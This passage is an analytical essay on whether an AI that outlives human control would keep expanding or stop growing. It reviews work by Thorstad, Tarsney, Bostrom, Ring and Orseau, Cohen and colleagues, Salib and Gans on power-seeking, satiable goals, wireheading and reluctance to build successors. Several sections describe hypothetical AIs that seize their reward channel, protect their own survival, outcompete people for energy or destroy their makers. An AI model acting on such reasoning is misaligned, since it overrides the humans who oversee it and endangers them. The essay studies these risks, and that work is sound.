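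Thorstad objects to the argument that AIs would seize power on the grounds that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. He uses the name Goal Realization for the claim that some things, such as power, would make agents more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. A prediction of disaster requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

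An AI might have scruples too, but the bank example is less persuasive when applied to empty space, because a robbery has victims and an AI that took metal from a lifeless asteroid might harm nobody. Thorstad's point about degree still applies. Most people want some money but very few want all of it, and an AI could likewise want more resources without wanting to keep acquiring them forever.

Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues count states. He replaces their single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the other options offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If Turner and colleagues accept this, engineers have an easy way to keep AIs harmless. They could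 reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally, but they would then be abandoning the counting method that led them to conclude that agents would avoid shutdown.

Dreamland resembles a stagnant AI occupied only with its own thoughts. Counting states could therefore support a prediction of stagnation as easily as one of growth, depending on how finely one distinguishes the states available to an AI that stays at home. Someone who expects growth might answer that a bigger computer would hold a bigger Dreamland, but that argument depends on the uses of resources rather than the count of states.

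Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if it would stay on under most rearrangements of those values. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think it was mere luck that these numbers weren't swapped.

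The best reply is that training does go wrong. In an experiment Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and the agent came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples involve very simple systems, and that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. He adds that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave the right moral reasons when it refused his suggestion of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research.

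A system's refusal in conversation is evidence that it understands a moral reason, but much weaker evidence that it would act on that reason. Thorstad (2024) says that anyone who expects AIs to understand morality and ignore it must argue for this. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that such an AI is possible. The key-collecting agent does suggest a source of growth that the theorems leave out. Training could turn a useful means into a final goal, and an AI might then accumulate things for their own sake.

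### When the usefulness of power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea without relying on Turner and colleagues' reward functions. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function comes from a random process. The process must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and must almost never produce an agent indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power as the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

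This random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers every lottery another does and some more. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, because they can make it better at pursuing whatever it wants, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Survival usually extends the range too, because a dead agent faces a single lottery, which a living one could roughly match by doing nothing. Free information can never shrink the range, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind.

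Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but points out that they imply that an agent that gains from a wider range of lotteries will make some sacrifice or take some risk to get that range.

But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then Tarsney's definitions may not rank the options. He proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what his random agent would choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first action, which gives it an expected utility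 of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9.

Which action offers more power depends on the sort of agent choosing. If an AI had to choose between stronger defences at home and a fleet of probes, it might want the defences if it was easy to please, because they would protect it from the few outcomes it disliked. An AI that was hard to please might prefer the probes if they gave it a better chance of getting the one thing it wanted.

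The exception is an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, whatever it wanted. Since expected utility changes smoothly with the range of available lotteries, near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to try, unless its prospects were already very good or trying had serious downsides. Tarsney expects the argument to be much weaker in a world of many competing powers, where an agent could not hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking more might involve great risks and the loss of other things it wanted.

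He also considers agents that simply dislike seeking power, as Thorstad's law-abiding citizen might. Because an agent could have this dislike, no argument from usefulness can show that it is certain to seek power. But if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, Tarsney thinks it natural to assume that it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The usefulness of power could then still make power-seeking more likely than not. This reply applies only when we know nothing about the agent's basic preferences, and designers may be able to make a dislike of seeking power much more likely.

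### What follows for growth

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems imply that an AI has a reason to colonise a region when it can gain more resources there than it uses, and can use the gain to do better elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. He objects that designers could teach an AI to give great weight to the region where humans live. But designers have less reason to give any weight to barren star systems, so an AI with this safeguard could still have a reason to colonise them. Thorstad also suggests giving the AI a utility function with an upper bound. This might weaken the reason to colonise a good deal, because an AI near that bound would have little left to gain.

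The tendency that Turner and colleagues show across possible reward functions is to keep options open before settling on one. The agent that takes the right-hand door then enters its favourite room and stays there for ever. In their model, alternating between two such rooms is never strictly better than staying in one. A successor AI that followed this pattern might gather resources for a million years, arrange everything as it wanted, and then stop. The theorem couldn't show endless growth in any case, because the model has a finite number of states.

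The value of additional options can also fall quickly. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a patient agent that can choose among n end states has a power of n/(n + 1). Going from one end state to three raises its power from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 0.0005. A larger set is still more likely to contain the best end state, but the expected improvement may be too small to justify much effort. This depends on rewards having an upper limit. If each new region could contain something far better than anything the agent had found before, the improvement would not necessarily shrink.

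Tarsney's special case comes closest to a prediction, but it mainly concerns how an AI might come to direct the future. An AI that already directs it has most of the power that was available on Earth. Whether it needs much more depends on which outcomes it cares about. It may have almost everything it needs if it cares only about its home planet, but it would need some way of acting in other galaxies to control what happens there.

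The difference affects how much risk the AI should accept. Suppose it rates its prospects at 0.8 if it stays at home, at 0.9 if it colonises successfully, and at 0 if a colony turns against it and destroys it. An expected-utility maximiser would colonise if the chance of that disaster was below one in nine. If it rated its prospects at home at 0.999, and successful colonies would raise them only to 0.9995, it would colonise only if the chance was below about one in 2,000.

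## Which final goals would let an AI stop growing?

An AI could stop growing if it had a goal that it could nearly finish, that concerned only a certain place or period, or that growth would spoil. For example, an AI that gives itself a 0.999 chance of achieving its goal by staying at home has almost nothing to gain from other galaxies. The theorem-prover could never be in that position, because every new star would let it prove more theorems.

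### Goals that an AI can satisfy

A satiable goal is a final goal that an agent can meet fully, or almost fully, with limited resources. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of oxygen in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface. Once she has enough air, she stops worrying about it, and she probably doesn't keep a growing stock of oxygen canisters at home.

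A simple utility function with this property is

U(R) = 1 − exp(−R/K),

where R is the amount of resources the AI controls and K sets how fast satisfaction comes. Utility is 0 when the AI has nothing, and it climbs towards 1 without ever quite getting there.

| Resources held | Utility | Most that further growth could add |
|---|---|---|
| K | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 3K | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 5K | 99.3% | 0.67% |
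| 10K | 99.9955% | 0.0045% |

The last column is also the largest risk of ruin the AI should accept in return for unlimited resources. If it expands and has a probability p of losing everything, its expected utility is at most 1 − p, which exceeds the utility of staying put only if p is smaller than exp(−R/K).

Suppose the AI holds 10K and estimates a 0.01% chance that a colony would turn against it and destroy it. That risk lowers its expected utility by about 0.01 percentage points, more than twice what all the resources in the universe could add, so it doesn't found the colony. An AI whose utility rose in direct proportion to its resources would accept any risk of ruin below 50% to double what it had.

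A satiated AI doesn't want more resources, but it may still have reason to expand for security. Suppose the same AI has a 1% chance of being destroyed at home, perhaps by an asteroid or a fault in its own machinery, and a colony would reduce this to 0.9%. The colony then improves its chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, ten times what it loses through the risk of a revolt. It should build the colony even if it has no use for the metal or sunlight there.

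How far this motive drives expansion depends on the danger. If each site has an independent 1% chance of destruction, the first colony cuts the chance of losing every site from 1% to 0.01%. A second colony would cut it by slightly less than 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the 0.01% risk of a revolt, so the AI would stop at two sites. But if the danger is a hostile civilisation that could conquer both sites, the risks aren't independent, and the AI might want to be as strong as the strongest rival it could imagine.

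The size of K also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that can be satisfied may still be hard to satisfy. If K is the output of one power station, the AI has enough almost at once. If K is the output of a whole galaxy, the AI must settle ten galaxies to reach 10K, and for the first million years an observer could not tell it apart from an AI that wanted everything.

### Local goals, deadlines and discounting

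An AI that cares only about its home planet gets no direct benefit from matter elsewhere. Bostrom argues that it might still want that matter for defences and for computers to plan the planet's affairs. If the planning were easy, extra computers would soon stop being useful. An AI that wanted only to keep one garden watered, for example, would quickly have all the computing power it needed to plan the watering, though it could still want more matter to defend the garden.

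Goals can have limits in time too. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that a player whose main aim is to win a timed game of chess has no reason to spend that time gathering resources for better play. Omohundro's chess robot could always benefit from hardware and better software because it had no time limit. If it had one, it would have little time to gather anything, and no reason to act once the game was over.

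An AI with one deadline would hardly direct the future for long. A recurring deadline is more plausible, such as an order for exactly ten million paperclips every year. This AI would always have a reason to protect itself, because it must survive to meet the next deadline.

A softer limit comes from discounting, which means valuing a payoff less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of r a year, a payoff t years away keeps 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its value. A payoff 1,000 years away keeps about 0.005% of its value at 1% a year, and about 37% at 0.1%. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so businesses may have little reason to train AIs to care about the very distant future. She adds that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones, though this isn't clear.

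Discounting matters less when launching a probe takes little energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion probes, reaching one galaxy takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about five millionths of a second. If sending a probe to a star 1,000 years away took the same amount, a single year of that star's output would be worth hundreds of millions of times the energy used, even after discounting at 1% a year.

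The same discount rate does rule out other galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, and a probe traveling at 80% of light speed would take about 3.1 million years to reach it. The fraction of the payoff's value left after that delay would start with more than 13,000 zeros after the decimal point.

Bostrom explains why an AI that discounts the future might not stop after filling its own neighbourhood. A colony founded 100 million years from now is worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources spent on the probe that founds it. Each settled star can send a probe to the next one, a few years' flight away, and each step can be worthwhile when its turn comes. An AI with a discount rate of 1% might therefore settle the whole Milky Way, one star at a time, without ever sending a probe to Andromeda.

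A discount rate would keep the AI at home only if it made even the nearest star unattractive. Suppose a colony there took 40 years to produce any benefit, including the flight and the construction of a solar swarm. If the AI had to consider only the energy it would spend, it would still go unless its discount rate was above roughly 100% a year, at which each year of delay halves the value of a benefit. The risk that the colony might rebel could keep the AI at home at a much lower rate.

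### Goals that favour restraint

An AI can also dislike growth for its own sake. It might value unspoiled planets, thrift, or keeping its activities inside the Solar System. Designers who worried about losing control might well choose goals like these, but they would have to word them carefully.

An AI that wants never to disturb another planet would stay at home. But an AI that wants as many planets as possible to remain undisturbed has a reason to post guards around other stars, because somebody else might disturb the planets there, and posting those guards is a modest form of colonisation.

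The effect of a goal of saving energy depends just as much on how the goal is defined. An AI that wants to use as little energy as possible might switch off most of its own machinery, but one that wants to waste as little as possible might enclose the stars to capture their light, nearly all of which now escapes into empty space.

### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving an AI a final goal with a definite end may not be enough to make it stop expanding. His example is an AI whose only final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making and counting them, it still can't be certain that the count is right, because its sensors may be faulty or its memories false. It can reduce the small chance of failure by building better instruments and counting again. Since nothing else matters to this AI, another count has a higher expected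 utility than stopping, and more resources allow more counts. The argument doesn't depend on the number of paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, makes it with ten.

The gains from recounting shrink very fast. Suppose the first count leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error, and each recount makes an error a thousand times less likely. The second recount then lowers the chance of error by less than one in a billion. Bostrom accepts this, but says the AI would carry on as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

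The argument depends heavily on that condition. An AI with a second goal would soon have a better use for the same resources. Even an AI with no other goal should stop once a recount is more likely to damage a paperclip than to reveal a mistake.

The wording of the goal also matters. Gallow's Sia, who wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, has no reason to gather resources before the delivery. Afterwards she might, to build instruments for checking that the milk arrived, since she could still bring some if it hadn't. If her goal were to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, checking after that would be pointless because she could no longer change whether she had succeeded.

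An AI told to make ten million paperclips each year is an intermediate case. It can't correct a year's batch after that year ends, and until then it must weigh the benefit of more checking against the risk to next year's production. After thousands of recounts, an error may be less likely than a disaster caused by dismantling the planet to build more instruments. For an AI that still lived among people, one such disaster would be human resistance. A successor AI would not face that resistance, so it could keep counting for longer.

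One proposed remedy is satisficing, which means accepting the first plan that is good enough. The designers might ask for a 95% chance of the right number of paperclips instead of the best possible chance. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the worry that the same problem would return, because the machine could never be fully certain that it had reached 95%. An AI could avoid this by acting on its best estimate without requiring certainty about it.

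A goal that only requires a "good enough" result doesn't determine which plan the AI will choose. One workshop would meet the standard, and so would ten thousand workshops spread across the asteroid belt. The AI has no reason to prefer the larger plan but no reason to avoid it either, so the outcome may depend on which plan it thinks of first. That plan might be to build another machine to do the job, and that machine might be a maximiser.

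Designers could instead limit the AI's effort, for example by subtracting utility for every unit of energy it uses. The AI would then stop recounting when the energy for another count would subtract more utility than the count would add. This works well when effort is easy to measure, but badly for von Neumann probes, because the AI builds only one probe and that probe's descendants do the rest. The designers would have to specify how much of what happens afterwards counts as the AI's own effort.

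Some researchers are trying to make AIs averse to risk. The function 1 − exp(−R/K) describes what economists call constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that an agent's attitude to a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how much it already has. Such an agent refuses any fifty-fifty bet in which it could lose more than about 0.69K, however large the prize. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil this attitude in four language models by writing a constitution, a document describing the character they wanted, and training the models to follow it.

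The character-trained models had never seen the format of the test decisions, but they performed about as well as models trained directly on it. On two of the four, the character training also carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of decision. Dhoot and colleagues hope that a risk-averse AI with bad goals would rather make a deal with humans than rebel.

Risk aversion limits an AI's growth only when growing is riskier than not growing. After humans have lost control, staying on one planet might be the riskier choice, and a cautious AI would then have a stronger reason to spread than a reckless one. An AI's answers on a benchmark are also limited evidence of what it would do with real power.

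### One wish left over

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have only satiable goals. They expect it to have many complicated preferences, and a single insatiable one would make the whole set insatiable. A person who has enough oxygen can still want to improve the world. Likewise, an AI might meet nearly all of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, then use everything else in the universe for the goal that remained.

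They describe two other ways an AI could stay unsatisfied. Like Bostrom's paperclip counter, it might never be sure that it had achieved its goal. Or it might have something to protect until the end of time, and want defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could spend extra energy checking the colour and stopping anyone from repainting it.

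A leftover goal leads an AI to grow only if it could contribute enough utility to outweigh the risks. Suppose the satiable AI also gains a trillionth of a unit of utility for every star it holds, which is negligible at home. The 762 million galaxies within reach of fusion probes, at a hundred billion stars each, would bring it some 76 million units, compared with at most one unit from everything else it wants. But if the leftover goal could never contribute more than 0.005% of a unit, a 0.01% risk of ruin would still keep the AI at home.

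Complicated goals could also include a wish for restraint. An AI with many preferences is more likely to have an insatiable one, but also more likely to have one that counts against taking over other worlds. To keep the AI at home, the wish for restraint would have to outweigh the insatiable preference. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one insatiable preference is enough to leave an AI unsatisfied, but they don't show that a wish for restraint would usually be outweighed.

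Grace disputes an assumption behind these arguments, that a useful AI would maximise anything. Perfect maximisation needs more computation than any physical system can carry out, so she calls every real goal-directed system a pseudo-agent. Some come much closer to maximising than others. A thermostat is far from it, while a system near the other extreme would keep your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

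She uses the term "weak pseudo-agent" for a system that makes an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a household machine that follows a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy the house very reliably, but none of its rules would lead it to consider self-improvement, let alone expansion to the asteroid belt.

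Omohundro would expect a more reflective AI to find and remove the inconsistencies in its preferences. Grace thinks the repairs could fail. For example, an AI might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. Suppose it notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but it now likes pears and bananas equally, so it is just as inconsistent as before.

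She also suspects that customers would not want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. An AI that worked to make Walmart profitable could plan and forecast very well without wanting to rearrange the universe for Walmart's benefit.

A successor AI would have no customers to restrain it, but it might keep the habits they paid for. An economy of such machines could repeat its routines for a very long time, or break down when conditions changed and no rule applied. Grace says that the pressure on an AI to become more like a maximiser must have some finite strength, and that how fast it acts is an empirical question. This is a reasonable point about the next few decades, but it is less reassuring over ten million years, because even slight pressure would have time to change the AI unless, like the household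 machine, it had no process that could change it.

The disagreement is largely about whether training produces agents that search widely for ways to get what they want or agents that act from habit. A single unsatisfied desire might lead an agent that searches widely to expand into space, while one that acts from habit might never do anything about it.

### Agents that reward themselves

An AI could be satisfied more quickly through self-reward, also called wireheading, which means obtaining a reward directly instead of doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. An AI that had fixed its reward at the maximum might seem to have no further use for the world.

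Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything that the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change what comes out. At first the box changes nothing. They considered four idealised agents, all based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power:

- The reward-seeker sets the box to show it a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
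- The goal-seeker, which wants to observe that it has reached some goal, makes the box produce those observations if this is quicker than reaching the goal.
- The prediction-seeker, which wants to predict its next observation correctly, makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeker, which wants to learn about its environment, avoids relying on the box because the box only hides what it wants to know.

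The reward-seeker will start using the box before it is sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, thinks an advanced AI becomes more likely to interfere with its own reward at each stage of self-improvement, and that it might then stop all outside activity. He mentions other possible reasons an AI might halt, such as finishing its task or concluding that no fact about the world can justify its goals.

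Turchin also describes how self-reward could lead to growth. If the reward is a number in memory with no upper limit, a larger memory can hold a larger number. Sixty-four bits can store a whole number up to about 18 billion billion, and every extra bit doubles that maximum. An AI that wanted the number to be as high as possible might turn planets into memory. A reward with a fixed maximum, like the one in Ring and Orseau's model, removes this incentive.

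An agent that falsifies its own reward still needs to stay alive. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. They compared the reward-seeker with a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program intact. In a simplified case, the best behaviour for the two was identical, because the reward-seeker gets the maximum reward at every step for as long as its program survives. The reward-seeker can also still watch for threats, since it needs to falsify only its reward and not its other observations. The goal-seeker is worse off because it may have to give up seeing its real surroundings to maintain its delusion. It might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

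A wish to survive can discourage innovation. Ring and Orseau argue that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If it suspects that an action would cause the environment to delete its program, it never tries that action again, so it never learns whether the danger has passed or never existed. A successor AI with this attitude might abandon whole fields of research. The knowledge-seeker also becomes more timid when it can die, but it keeps investigating the world.

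*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a further reason to expect self-reward. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are pleased with the state of the world, and leave it to work out what pleased them. The agent may conclude that the goal was for the reward to be sent. No observation can prove this wrong, because the reward arrives whenever the people are pleased. The agent then has a reason to take control of the process that delivers the reward.

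They expect such an agent to stay active afterwards. The University of Oxford's article about this work, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, reports their conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy, leaving none to grow food. Energy is useful even to an agent with a perfect reward because the reward could still be interrupted. The agent can always add another generator or layer of defence, and each one makes an interruption slightly less likely.

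The agent's time horizon affects how far it would expand. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker gives equal weight to each step up to a fixed distance ahead and no weight to anything later. If that distance were a century, the agent would have no reason to prepare now for a danger 10,000 years away. It might defend itself where it is and never send out a probe. If a slow danger needed more than a century of preparation, the agent might start too late, so it might stagnate for a long time and then die. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness and risk aversion as possible remedies for self-reward, but have concerns about both.

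Training by reward may not produce an agent that wants reward. A person can know that a drug would give intense pleasure and still refuse it, and an AI could understand exactly how to seize its reward and have no wish to do so. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends deliberately designing agents that judge outcomes by their model of the world instead of by the signals they receive. Such an agent would gain nothing from a delusion box, a device that feeds it false signals, because its model would include the fact that the signals were false. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would also fail at ordinary tasks. The same design would remove a possible reason to stop growing. A theorem-prover that cared about real theorems, and not about a signal reporting them, would still want to expand to another star.

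## Would an AI refuse to build a more capable successor?

An AI that wants to prove theorems would benefit from building a more capable AI only if the new one also wanted to prove theorems. If it wanted something else, it could take over the computers, and its maker might be unable to stop it. People run the same risk when they build machines more capable than themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that capable machines would recognise this danger and avoid building more capable ones. Their reluctance would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. The argument mainly concerns innovation, but parts of it also apply to replication.

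### Why an AI might fear what it builds

Salib starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens humanity. Its premises are that a very capable AI could have almost any goal, that survival and resources help with most goals, and that alignment (making an AI's goals match its maker's) is hard. None of these premises requires the maker to be human. Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful machine to collect steel. The new machine starts dismantling its maker's hardware, and destroys the maker when the maker tries to interfere.

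The paperclip AI could try copying its own goal into the new machine instead, but Salib expects many trained goals to refer to the agent that has them. Developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, because rewarding it for every paperclip made anywhere in the world would teach it very little. An AI trained this way may aim to make paperclips itself. A successor given the same goal would also aim to make them itself, so the two would compete for metal.

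Rewarding both machines whenever either makes a paperclip would remove that conflict but might create another. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to value something that accompanied the reward in training, as the agent did when it came to value keys instead of open chests. Salib compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who value food for its own sake, few of whom would agree to starve in return for more fertile descendants.

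In his main example, an AI rewarded for making paperclips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI never cared about paperclips as such, so it sees the successor as wasting metal. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor either, because with current methods that goal is spread across billions of numerical parameters, which the AI would first have to learn to interpret.

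Salib thinks most capable trained agents would have misgeneralised goals. Many different goals earn nearly the same reward during training, and an agent that happens to start with one may keep building on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around, much as it is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than about distant descendants. And developers tend to discard systems that visibly chase the reward signal itself.

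Exact copies can also be a problem. An AI that wants to be the one bending metal would create a rival each time it copied itself. Even copies with a common goal might behave as a group in ways that none of them wanted, as corporations and governments sometimes do. But a theorem-prover that values every theorem equally, no matter who proves it, has much less reason to fear its copies.

### Six orders in which three abilities might appear

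Salib argues that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved system. He considers all six possible orders and gives a first estimate of how dangerous each would be to humans.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, pauses when it sees the risk, and resumes once it can align successors | Moderate |
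| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can both align and improve | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers "see risk, improve, align" by far the most likely order, because he expects AIs to solve easier problems before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be very good at machine-learning research. Alignment looks harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. Salib adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance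 the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, the leading language model he discusses, could explain the risk but did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI must recognize the risk before it can improve itself. An AI could try thousands of changes to its code and keep whichever scored best on a test, without knowing its own goals. Salib allows for this kind of improvement but expects it to be less reliable than deliberate research. Even an AI that can explain the risk may fail to act on it, as people do.

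Salib thinks an AI near human level would probably understand the danger but not yet be able to remove it. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off near that point for a time, at least if the AIs get to decide. He adds that people could still push capabilities further themselves. The prediction is therefore hard to test while people decide what to train, because continued progress wouldn't refute it and a slowdown might only mean that developers had run short of money or chips.

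Even if Salib is right, an AI might only delay improving itself, not stagnate. In all six orders, the AI goes on to improve itself once it has the abilities it needs. It would stop for good only if it never learned to align a successor. Salib says the pause could be indefinite if alignment is much harder than the other two problems, and would last longer if the AI stopped at a lower level of capability. A successor AI might then be stuck, because it would need to be more intelligent to solve alignment but couldn't safely become more intelligent until it had done so.

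Salib also argues that scenarios in which alignment is solved early are less dangerous to people than they look. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. That may be reassuring about human survival, but early alignment would make a long pause less likely, because an AI that could easily pass its goals on to a successor would have little reason to wait, whether or not those goals suited anyone else.

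### Gans's economic model

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model. It describes what economists call a jungle economy, where stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. People's strengths range from 0 to 1. An AI that wants resources to make paperclips starts with a strength of 0 but can spend resources to become stronger. If f(s) is the amount held by people of strength s, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses the y that maximises

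∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

Suppose people at every strength hold equal amounts of resources, totaling one unit. If c(y) = 0.3y², each increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, so the AI takes everything and has 0.7 units left for paperclips. If c(y) = y², the AI stops at a strength of 0.5, having taken half a unit and used a quarter of a unit.

Gans then makes two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would use every resource it could get, including those of the AI that switched it on, to become stronger. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off.

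But it does switch on research AIs, which have no power to take anything from their maker. A research AI would not activate a power specialist either, because the specialist would endanger it too. Gans's AI therefore goes on innovating and may learn to turn wood products into metal for paperclips. It refrains only from gaining the power to take other agents' property, for example by pulling down their buildings for metal. This benefits humans, who would lose resources to the AI only through voluntary trade. The restriction would limit an AI much less in an otherwise empty solar system, where nobody owns the asteroids.

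Salib describes the assumptions slightly differently. The first is that an AI could improve only by creating narrower models specialised in power, and the second is that it could not solve alignment. He considers both highly debatable and tries not to rely on them.

Gans discusses ways his result could fail. The paperclip AI might order the specialist to hand over whatever it took and then switch itself off. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain that nobody would need it again and might keep gathering power just in case, much as Bostrom's AI can never be certain it has made a million paperclips. A more serious possibility is that the paperclip AI could become more capable while remaining a single mind, and still commit itself to its original goal. Gans accepts that it would then have no specialist to fear and could go back to taking everything.

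### How sure would the AI need to be?

Gans's AI refuses because it is certain to lose everything. A real AI would probably have to estimate how likely that is. Suppose it has a 60% chance of reaching its goal without building a successor. A more capable successor would raise this to 95% if it shared the goal, and reduce it to 0 if it didn't. If p is the probability that the successor shares the goal, building it gives the AI a 0.95p chance of success. This is better than 60% if p is above 0.6/0.95, or about 63%.

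More generally, let q be the AI's chance of success without a successor, w its chance with an aligned one, and v its chance with a misaligned one. It should build the successor if

p > (q − v)/(w − v).

| No successor (q) | Aligned successor (w) | Misaligned successor (v) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 0 | 63% |
| 60% | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 95% | 0 | 11% |
| 95% | 99% | 0 | 96% |
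| 99% | 99.9% | 0 | 99.1% |

A misaligned successor might still do some of what the AI wanted, so the AI could accept more risk. Rivals would increase the acceptable risk even more. If they cut the AI's current chance of success to 10%, it should build a successor even if it is only about 11% sure that the successor would be aligned.

As the last two rows show, when an improvement brings an AI closer to its goal, it can accept less risk from the next one. An AI with a satiable goal might therefore build a few generations of successors and then stop, even if it kept getting better at alignment.

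The theorem-prover's goal has no such ceiling. If each generation could prove twice as many theorems as the last, building a successor would be worthwhile whenever the AI was more than 50% confident that the successor would keep its goal. At 90% confidence per step, the chance that the goal survives 20 generations is only about 12%, but the expected number of theorems grows more than 127,000-fold. Growth needn't stop if the goal changes, since the new AI may have its own reasons to expand.

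An AI might prefer to wait, an option these calculations leave out. Suppose it is 70% sure of alignment, so building a successor immediately gives it a 66.5% chance of success. A thousand years of research would raise its confidence to 99%, but it runs a one-in-10,000 risk of destruction each year. If it can still reach its goal afterwards, waiting gives it about an 85% chance of success. A patient AI without rivals should wait in this case, and it might look stagnant to an outside observer for the whole thousand years.

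### Proving that a successor can be trusted

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that take an action only if they can prove that it will achieve their goal. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor.

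Suppose such an agent is considering whether to build a more capable successor that reasons from the same axioms. The agent can't check every decision in advance, since the successor will think of things the agent can't. The agent knows only that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does. To rely on those proofs, the agent must be able to prove that whatever the axioms prove is true.

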